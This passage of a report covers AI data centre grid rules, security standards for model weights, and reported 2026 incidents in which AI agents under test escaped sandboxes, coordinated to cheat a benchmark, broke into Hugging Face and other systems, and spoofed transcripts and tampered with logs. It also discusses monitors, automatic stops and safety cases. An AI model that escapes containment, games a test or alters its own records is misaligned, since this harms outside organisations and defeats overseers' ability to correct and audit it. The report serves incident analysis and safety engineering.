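If new data centres raise the chance of a shortage on each of those ten days to 3 per cent, the expected total is 0.3 days a year, and the region fails the test. Planners can then add power stations or find customers who will use less on those days. The criterion counts days, so a brief shortage affecting one town and a long one affecting a whole state each count as one day.

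This problem is already pressing in PJM's area. The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* reports a supply shortfall of about 6.8 gigawatts, as much as several of the largest AI facilities use. On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. Their proposals include flexible service for customers who can reduce their use on request, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The proposals vary by region.

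### From advice to binding rules

NERC first responded to the 2024 event with advice. In September 2025, it issued an alert recommending practices for large loads. A second alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), reported that responses to the first showed grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures. Issued on 4 May 2026, it set out seven "essential actions". Companies had to answer 33 questions about these actions by 3 August, but they face no penalty for failing to carry out the actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC's separate guideline on large loads is also voluntary.

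FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued six days before the July event, gave NERC until 31 December to submit the first mandatory standards. FERC also expected rules by then for registering the companies responsible for computational loads, meaning demand from servers, storage and networking equipment. NERC must explain by 1 March 2027 what further standards it plans.

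The draft standards have three parts, according to NERC (2026). CLO-001 covers connection studies and the data for modelling a site, CLO-002 covers communication and data during operation, and CLO-003 covers coordinating protection settings and recording disturbances. In the Virginia case, these standards could have revealed the counting scheme before the line failed.

NERC also narrowed the proposed scope. In April, it suggested registering sites that use at least 20 MW and connect at 60 kilovolts (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). By October, when the standards passed their final industry ballot, it had raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). Every large AI facility uses far more than 50 MW. But 40 smaller data centres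 of 45 MW each could together drop 1,800 MW, more than in the 2024 event, and the standards would cover none of them.

The first standards also omit the most direct remedy, a minimum requirement for ride-through, which is the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. NERC expects to address this in 2027. Rather than wait, PJM proposed its own requirements on 16 November for sites of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to comply before operating, and existing ones would generally have a year. PJM (2026) maintains that compliance would have reduced the effects of the July event. It already serves about 10 GW of such load and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030.

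| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NERC alerts and guideline | In force, but without penalties |
| NERC standards on data, studies and protection | Before FERC |
| NERC ride-through standard | Expected in 2027 |
| PJM ride-through requirements | Before FERC, with a requested start of 16 January 2027 |
| Limits on how fast demand may change in PJM's area | Still to be developed |

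Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM made separate submissions in November. Texas RE, which oversees reliability standards in Texas, estimated that FERC would approve NERC's submission in the first quarter of 2027. PJM plans to develop limits on how quickly power demand can change later, so its November proposal does little about the swings in demand caused by AI training.

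Texas and Ireland also have rules to address shortages. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new loads of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator decided that new data centres must provide generation or storage to match the demand they request. These measures help with shortages, but a site that suddenly switches to its own generators can still disturb the grid. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has separately proposed ride-through requirements for large electronic loads.

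### Can data centres stay connected without damaging equipment?

Data centre owners told NERC that they use protection systems to prevent equipment outages. Cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage, and AI racks quickly overheat without cooling. Under a widely used tolerance curve from the Information Technology Industry Council, computers should withstand a complete loss of voltage for only 20 milliseconds. After that, they need at least 70 per cent of normal voltage. The 2024 dips were deeper and longer than the curve allows, so operators could not leave servers exposed to them.

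Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, replies that the line fault in July 2026 was cleared normally and that the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid". PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics disconnected them during minor disturbances. It approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

The two positions can be reconciled fairly easily, because protecting a server for a tenth of a second does not require leaving the grid for hours. A battery-based UPS can power the computers during the dip and then return them to the grid. If a counting scheme is the only obstacle, changing its settings may be enough, though frequent switching could wear out the batteries. Replacing rotary systems or making cooling equipment more tolerant of dips would cost much more, especially at existing sites.

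Operators also worry about delay, which can cost more than equipment. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board in October that a plan to study new power stations and large loads together might slow connections. The coalition was not objecting to ride-through tests, but these could also delay a site's opening. Operators could limit the delay by testing UPS settings at the factory and choosing suitable equipment before construction.

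## What do security standards require against theft and sabotage?

Unlike a fire code, a standard against theft has to specify the kind of thief it must stop, because a lock that stops an amateur may not stop an intelligence agency. Four documents from 2026, none legally binding in itself, deal with the security of AI facilities: a March draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group; a May specification from the European standards body ETSI; a July draft from NIST; and an August design for inference sites from RAND.

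### RAND's five security levels

The US non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) introduced the scale from SL1 to SL5 in a report on protecting model weights. The report focused on weights partly because stealing them costs far less than training a model. Estimates at the time put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while anyone with the weights could generate about 750 words for less than half a cent. RAND counted at least one past leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

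The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They compiled a list of ways to steal weights, and the experts then estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. The list has 38 entries, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

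Each security level (SL) corresponds to one class of attacker. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, says that SL1 stops only amateurs, SL3 protects against cybercrime groups and insiders, and SL5 protects a target that a state has made a priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the SL5 attacker to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

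RAND's feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The original SL scale covers only the copying or imitation of model weights, so a site could reach SL5 even if a saboteur could easily corrupt its training data or cut off its power.

### An attacker instead of a frequency

The battery-room calculation needed the probability of a fire with and without the protective system. A security level doesn't give the equivalent probabilities for theft. An SL2 site might lose nothing for ten years because no capable attacker is interested, then have its weights stolen within a month of training a more valuable model. Security levels are closer to the N-1 rule for power grids, which also doesn't take probability into account.

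RAND leaves the choice of security level to the company, so the company decides how much risk is acceptable. In its later work on protecting research secrets, RAND calls the framework descriptive, meaning that it sets out what a company would need if it wanted to stop a given class of attacker. A company that chooses SL3 accepts the risk of theft by a capable state and should say so openly.

Under ALARP, the company could not stop there, because it could not reject a cheap measure just because it is on the SL5 list. Following good practice instead of doing a calculation may work at the lower levels, where RAND says most leading developers might already be using the measures. But it does not work at SL5, because current best practice falls short of that level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

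ALARP also concerns harm to people, so the safety benefit of preventing a model's theft is preventing the harm that someone would otherwise do with it. That harm is much harder to estimate than the model's commercial value. The commercial value is not a safety benefit, but under HSE's checklist it can count as a saving that reduces the net cost of a measure, like the chips in the battery-room example.

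### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its main example is a company close to fully automating AI research. Version 0.1 of its standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as security features that must be built into a data hall or designed into a chip before manufacturing begins.

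The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, many of which contain blanks for an organisation to fill in. For example, one control calls for entrances with two interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses, and the overlay specifies every entry and exit point of the restricted rooms. The overlay fills in blanks or adds guidance for 43 controls, ten of which mainly refer readers to NIST's existing advice on supply chains.

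| Area | Example of a requirement | What the drafters are unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to any outside network | Whether encrypted links between sites can withstand a state |
| Building | No windows unless safety codes require them | Whether companies can credibly certify their own rooms |
| Chips | Accelerators that block the host server from their memory | Whether such chips will be available in time |
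| Staff | Two people with the highest clearance present at all times | Whether private vetting is good enough without government help |
| Incoming data | Isolation and screening before use | Whether anyone can reliably detect hidden attacks |

The most sensitive machines sit in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within the company's closed network. A physical limit on outgoing data makes it slow to copy a model out of an enclave, even if every other defence fails. Thiergart and colleagues leave the size of the limit to each company, but a simple calculation shows what it might mean. To make copying a one-terabyte model take a year, the limit would have to be:

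8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 254,000 bits per second

That is about 5,000 words of plain text a second, enough for roughly 100 AI agents that each write 50 words a second. It could support a research team but not a popular chatbot. The limit would have to be lower if a thief could compress the model or needed only part of it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave.

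The same limit makes it difficult to train one model at several sites. Enclaves at different sites are not allowed a direct network connection, so large amounts of data have to be carried on encrypted disks. Current methods of distributed training exchange results far more often than a courier could deliver them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a daily exchange for one kind of training but call the idea speculative. Microsoft's approach of linking distant data centres with dedicated fibre would not be possible for the most sensitive models.

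In the rest of the closed network, links between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. Using different manufacturers guards against common-cause failure, as does fitting a standby pump of a different make.

The restricted rooms follow US rules for facilities that handle secret intelligence. They have soundproofing, electromagnetic shielding and no wireless equipment. The racks that process protected models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Staff need one of five clearance levels, and the company repeats its checks every 13 to 18 months, checking people with the greatest access most often.

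Meeting some of these requirements depends on suppliers. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their memory protection, and the security guarantees for commercial chips don't cover physical attacks. AI companies can ask for better protection, but the few chip makers that could provide it can sell everything they produce to less demanding customers.

The task force consulted the heads of information security at OpenAI and others from leading AI companies, but the draft cautions that those named do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft has no legal force. The company's own security chief or site security manager would approve the restricted rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this provides. An executive under pressure to open a site is a poor substitute for an independent inspector. The draft contains no measures specifically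 against AI models that try to escape or sabotage research, although many of its limits would hinder them.

### NIST's draft and ETSI's specification

NIST's July draft, SP 800-239, analyzes threats rather than setting requirements. In it, Guo and Tomlinson discuss 14 threats and challenges and propose six groups of measures. The draft uses "AI data center" as shorthand but covers only the computing environment.

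Several of the threats lie in the hardware. Firmware, the low-level software built into components, can remain compromised after staff reinstall the operating system or replace a disk. On shared chips, one customer's data may stay in memory when the next customer's work begins. A defective chip can also give a wrong answer without reporting an error, a fault called silent data corruption. The fault is accidental, but its effect on a model may look like sabotage, so investigators need to consider both causes.

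Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording users' queries and the model's answers to detect attempts to imitate the model. They also favour "zero trust", which means checking every request, even those from inside the network. Confidential computing would hide data from the operator while the chips process it. A person should give final approval before critical actions, such as releasing a new model. When a server fails during training, the remaining machines could repeat only the lost work instead of returning to the last checkpoint.

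These measures are sensible, but most are too general to test. For example, the draft sets no time limit for noticing an intrusion and doesn't define how strong an attacker the site must withstand. NIST plans to combine the analysis with SP 800-234, its security overlay for supercomputers, to produce more specific guidelines. Companies outside government may use the draft voluntarily. Guo and Tomlinson took comments on it until 25 September.

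ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), also known as TS 104 033, is easier to check. It is meant for designers of the hardware and software on which AI runs, in data centres or smaller local installations. In ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Three provisions show the difference:

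- "Remote access of an account with root privilege shall be prohibited." (Root privilege is unrestricted control of a computer.)
- "An AI computing platform shall support and implement a secure boot mechanism." (Secure boot checks the start-up software for tampering.)
- "Log data should be protected such that it cannot be modified after being recorded."

ETSI recommends, but does not require, protecting logs from alteration and checking a model for tampering before using it. Intruders who can alter the logs may be able to hide what they did. ETSI does require the platform to recover a training run interrupted by a fault or an attack. It also requires operators to prevent customers who share a chip from using each other's share of it.

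ETSI's specification takes its baseline from a standard for internet-connected consumer devices. That is reasonable for basic measures such as encrypted communication, but consumer devices are not usually designed to withstand attacks by a hostile state. The specification does not grade its requirements by the strength of the attacker, so compliance does not correspond to any of RAND's levels. It also does not cover guards, walls or staff vetting. It is voluntary, and ETSI does not promise that following it will satisfy any law.

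### Sites that only run trained models

A site that only runs a finished model can be much simpler than one used for training or research, which need frequent changes to software and data. RAND's August design uses this simplicity and is meant to provide SL5 protection for the model's weights, its algorithms and the data that passes through it. RAND proposes giving such a site only the features it needs and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design follows its specification, for the most critical components. These proofs can rule out whole classes of error, but only if the specification is correct and the finished equipment matches the design.

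The restrictions at these sites resemble those in Comer and Young's STPA study. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency services would need to look closely at availability, because a site that keeps a model secret could still be out of service during a flood if no cleared technician is there to replace a failed server.

The proposal is a research report with no legal force. Even a site that worked as intended would protect only the finished model, so the developer would still have to protect the weights at the training site.

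### Do general standards suit training clusters?

FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares widely used security standards with the needs of AI training. It covers NIST's general frameworks, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and others. For simplicity, the analysis assumes a data centre with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. Its main finding is that the drafters of the usual standards did not have this kind of site in mind. It identifies six gaps, most of which the newer documents address at least partly:

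| Gap | Closest answer in the newer documents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Most traffic stays inside the cluster, where it is hard to inspect | The SL5 draft encrypts links between chips and limits what leaves | Companies have to set the limit |
| An intruder in the management system can reach the whole cluster | The SL5 draft requires chips to resist a compromised server | The intruder may still be able to stop the work |
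| Buyers depend on a few hardware suppliers | The SL5 draft and ETSI require checks on start-up software | Buyers have little bargaining power |
| Checkpoints are copies of the model | The SL5 draft keeps protected weights in enclaves | ETSI only recommends checking models for tampering |
| Monitoring is difficult at such high speeds | NIST and ETSI recommend logging and detecting anomalies | Stopping a run to investigate is expensive |
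| Physical attack and electromagnetic leaks | The SL5 draft borrows rules for secret facilities | Attacks on power and cooling |

The first gap best supports FAI's claim. A conventional data centre can inspect traffic as it enters and leaves, and put barriers between departments. In a training cluster, inspecting every exchange between chips would slow training. Encrypting those exchanges, as the SL5 draft requires, protects them from eavesdroppers but makes them even harder to inspect. The design therefore relies on controlling which code may run and how much data may leave.

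But the gap is narrower than the finding might suggest, because operators lack instructions for applying controls to AI more than they lack controls. The SL5 Task Force took 42 of its overlay's 43 controls from SP 800-53 and the other from NIST's supply-chain guidance. The SP 800-53 catalogue was flexible enough to describe even these extreme measures, though the task force had to look elsewhere for construction rules. SP 800-234 already adapts the catalogue to supercomputers, which also have fast internal networks. FAI largely agrees, saying that many existing controls remain useful and recommending an overlay too.

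FAI would start with NIST's high-impact baseline, the set of controls for systems whose failure would do the most damage. Until an overlay exists, FAI advises operators to restrict access to checkpoints, isolate the management network and plan responses to events such as weight theft. NIST is developing AI overlays in a separate project, which it has renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. But the outline for one overlay, on predictive AI, assumes only the moderate-impact baseline (NIST, 2026). A developer worried about a hostile state would have to add a great deal to that baseline. NIST says the overlays are voluntary.

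Assuming one owner and one tenant also leaves out some of the hardest problems. For shared sites such as Abilene and Colossus 2, an overlay would have to specify which company disconnects an intruder and whether it can do so without stopping a competitor's work.

### Physical attack

The SL5 draft's physical measures mainly aim to prevent unauthorized entry and signal leakage. The draft requires a response to alarms within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. The five-minute limit seems to apply to a data hall, since staff cannot lock a running server in a safe.

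However, a saboteur may not need to enter the hall, because a large AI facility depends on substations, chillers and often gas turbines, and much of this equipment stands outdoors. The sites are also hard to hide, as Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images show. The SL5 draft lists the separation of shared power, cooling and fire-suppression systems as an open question. NIST leaves these systems to a separate effort, and ETSI's specification covers the computing platform. None of the three documents specifies how well a transformer or cooling plant must withstand an explosion or a drone attack.

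Part of the reason may be that a company can do little about a military attack, since governments control air defences. The company can still reduce the consequences, for example by keeping spare transformers and making sure staff have somewhere to shelter. It can also store a copy of the model at another site, but this gives thieves a second target. Keeping that copy encrypted and offline, with the key held elsewhere, would probably be the best compromise between protecting the model from destruction and protecting it from theft.

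Strong physical security can also endanger the people inside. Interlocking doors slow an evacuation unless they release during a fire. The SL5 draft requires a continuous escort for anyone without the highest clearance. A fire inspector like the one staff turned away at Daejeon could still enter with an escort, but firefighters could not wait for one. The draft also requires two people to authorise operations on protected weights. NIST's catalogue advises organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public safety requires an immediate response. An operator should therefore ensure that one person can shut down an overheating rack, even if copying a model requires two.

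### Research speed against theft prevented

Under the strictest measures, AI researchers working inside a weight enclave could not run code as soon as they wrote it, because all code must first pass tests and receive a digital signature. This would also affect safety research, because people who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights and often work by trying one small experiment after another. The SL5 draft reduces this disruption by allowing faster experiments elsewhere on the closed network, including experiments that AI models design and run.

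Ideas are even more expensive to protect than model weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply RAND's approach to the methods that make AI systems better. They point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these methods, so limiting outgoing data would not protect them. They recommend dividing research into compartments so that few people know a complete method. At the top two security levels, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. They leave companies to decide which ideas justify these measures.

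A rough calculation shows how much depends on the harm from a theft. Suppose that a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and that security restrictions waste a tenth of it, or $1 billion. Dividing that cost by the harm gives the reduction in the yearly probability of theft that would justify the restrictions. Under a test of gross disproportion with a factor of 10, a tenth of that reduction is enough. All the figures are invented:

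| Harm from a theft | Reduction needed if cost and benefit count equally | Reduction needed at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| $20 billion | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| $200 billion | 0.5 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

The restrictions are hard to justify if the main harm is lost sales, but they may be worthwhile, even if they rarely make a difference, when a thief could use the model to attack hospitals or power stations. The developer and the public will probably estimate the harm from such attacks differently, because most of it would fall on people other than the developer. That is a reason not to leave the choice of security level entirely to the developer.

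The benefit also depends on what other companies do. A thief who cannot steal from one developer may steal a similar model from a less careful one. RAND notes that guarding copies of a model is pointless once its developer publishes the weights. If a comparable public model appears a year later, the restrictions have provided one year of protection. That year may still be valuable if hospitals and power companies use it to strengthen their defences.

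Preparing for SL5 costs less than operating at SL5. A developer can build shielded rooms and order better chips now, then impose the strictest working rules only when a model becomes dangerous enough. There is a strong case for starting with the items that take longest to put in place, because adding them later may be impossible or extremely expensive. But the developer has to recognise the danger early enough to complete the switch. If the switch takes six months and a hostile state already wants the model, the state has those six months to steal it, and improving security afterwards won't recover the weights.

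## What happens when AI agents under training or test act outside the facility?

Most security standards aim to keep intruders out of an AI facility. In 2026, several break-ins began inside one, when AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got into other organisations' computers without being told to. The known losses were data and control of computers, not lives, but they fell on outsiders, as harm does when smoke or gas from an industrial site reaches its neighbours.

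### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. Agents escaped the sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

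About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI found that most already had the answer they needed but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. The attack therefore did not improve their scores.

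According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and limited internal data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Elsewhere, they used an account belonging to a customer of an unnamed company and took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, which the company had to rebuild. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

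| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
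| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach nine days after they first got into the company's systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had by then contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published a disclosure without knowing who was responsible. The earlier warnings matter more than this nine-day delay because acting on them could have prevented the breach. The first unauthorised internet access came more than six weeks before the attack.

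Two outside groups investigated the incident: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI asked the groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings and of the response after 19 July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. After the Daejeon fire, by contrast, a state auditor examined the operator's conduct.

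The records also needed checking because an AI agent, unlike a broken pump, can alter the records used to investigate it. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt's own summary (2026) mentions attempts to tamper with logs.

### Other incidents and the September pause

OpenAI later reviewed its models' past activity and found more cases. It disclosed six on 16 September and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Agents had also accessed non-public files on a medical statistics site run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*). In 53 other instances, images that ChatGPT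 users had provided ended up on image-hosting sites.

Estimates of the number of incidents vary because sources count different things. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, cites 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Tom's Hardware mentions "tens of thousands" of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but that figure isn't a count of accidents, since it includes failed attempts and some incidents came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour.

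According to METR, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training reached a public chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

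OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. METR and Redwood, in a separate pilot review, reported further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

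### Hazards, barriers and delays

The table below is an analysis in the terms of safety engineering, not OpenAI's own classification:

| | Hugging Face breach | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Agents with strong hacking skills that persisted with unsolved tasks | A research model able to get around network limits |
| Barrier that failed | Isolation from the internet | Isolation from the internet, then the automatic stop |
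| Barrier that was missing | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | An independent backup for the automatic stop |
| Delay before the operator knew | Nine days after the first access to Hugging Face | At most 15 minutes |
| Power to stop work | Staff considered stopping the test in June but thought it unnecessary | Engineers stopped the run by hand |

In July, too much depended on isolation. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Testing without them may be necessary to measure what a model can do, but it increases the danger.

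Monitoring creates less of a conflict, because watching an agent doesn't stop it from attempting the task. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. The expanded system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An inspector asking what more the operator could do would probably have started with monitoring.

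OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new monitoring. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring after learning from this incident. The quick alert in September is better evidence because the staff had no advance knowledge of what would happen.

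A safer test design could also have reduced the hazard itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. This resembles inherently safe design, which ISO/IEC rank above guards and alarms. Guards and alarms are still needed, because a useful test of a model's limits must include some tasks that the model may fail.

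The remaining failure was in communication and command. The people responsible for the July response did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. An STPA analyst would look for this kind of missing feedback and classify the decision to let the test continue in June as a missing stop command.

### What a safety case for training would have to argue

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to both developing and deploying models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results, so training can strengthen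 cheating if the grader rewards it.

The proposal asks for arguments about three layers of protection:

| Layer | What the developer must argue | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The run is unlikely to teach the model to cheat or exceed its permissions | Reviews of the tasks and graders |
| Containment | Agents cannot get out of the sandbox or the systems around it | Repeated break-out tests using versions of the model saved during training |
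| Monitoring | Staff will notice misbehaviour in time to stop it | A high detection rate for known kinds of misbehaviour, and deadlines for answering alerts |

OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If they did, training might reward the model for hiding bad intentions instead of behaving well, which would make monitoring less reliable. Operators should store the agents' transcripts so that nobody, including the agents, can alter them.

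*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account of who would judge the case. Someone other than the case's writers would first look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The board's safety committee would have access to the documents, and auditors would have enough access to check them. If someone found a flaw that undermined the case, a plan to pause all related runs would take effect.

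Giving each reviewer a veto is a stronger check than a majority vote, since one doubtful scientist can stop the work. But the reviewers all work for the company, which loses money and time when a run stops. OpenAI says the senior leader in charge of a run should answer for the run's safety case in performance reviews, which may help. In November, the company gave METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro describes their role as assessment and reporting, not approval.

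A safety case for training also differs from a decision to release a model. Before release, testers can examine the finished model together with the filters and monitoring that customers will get. At the start of a training run, nobody knows exactly how capable the model will become. If a version from the second week fails to break out in a test, a more capable version from the sixth week may still succeed, so the developer has to keep updating the safety case. The danger exists even if the company never releases the model, as with the research model behind the Hugging Face breach.

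The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. The Hugging Face attack happened during evaluation, so the guidelines, read narrowly, might not have required a case for that test. A case for the earlier training could still have helped, because OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages increased during a run that contributed to the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, is broader and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release.

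OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal consists of company guidelines, with no outside body to enforce them.

### Does any published standard cover this hazard?

No published standard appears to be written specifically for agents that break out during training or tests. The security drafts from NIST and the SL5 Task Force could help, but neither sets requirements specific to this hazard.

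OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Such a standard can require a company to have an incident procedure without specifying how quickly a stop must take effect. The framework applies to externally deployed models, but only "in some cases" to internal ones.

IEC 61508, the standard for automatic protective systems, offers a way to specify the stop. Suppose that an operator wants its automatic stop to fail in fewer than one attempt in ten, the weakest level that the standard sets for rarely used functions. It would need 29 successful tests in a row to have 95 per cent confidence in that figure, because a stop that fails one time in ten would pass all of them less than 5 per cent of the time:

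0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

For a limit of one failure in 100, it would need 299 tests. These figures are valid only if the tests resemble real incidents, which is doubtful if an agent might interfere with the stop. If the stop depends on the system it is supposed to control, no number of tests can make up for that.

OpenAI's newer system, Control Room, partly addresses this. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that it works from the infrastructure that runs the models rather than through each task's own shutdown mechanism. Work also stops automatically if the monitors find that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

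Halting the output cannot recover data that agents have already taken. To stop a model, the operator also has to know everywhere it is running. In July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by the 23rd, then found another copy in use and shut it down on the 29th. A fast stop could also disturb the power grid unless the operator reduces the load gradually.

### Did the pauses follow rules set in advance?

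The main pauses at OpenAI had different triggers, but mostly followed a judgement after something had gone wrong:

| Pause | Trigger | Was there a criterion in advance? | Basis for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-running model, before 20 July | New kinds of failure during use | None stated | New tests and monitoring, then limited access |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face breach and signs of dangerous hacking ability in the coming Astra model | Partly | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
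| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, September | A model in training reached the internet | None stated for a pause this wide | Break-out tests, repairs and OpenAI's own confidence |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first pause, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the two reasons for the second. Of these reasons, the possible danger from Astra comes closest to a criterion set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, already required safeguards during development if a model reached the "Critical" level of ability. But it required only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and gave no figure for deciding when to stop or restart.

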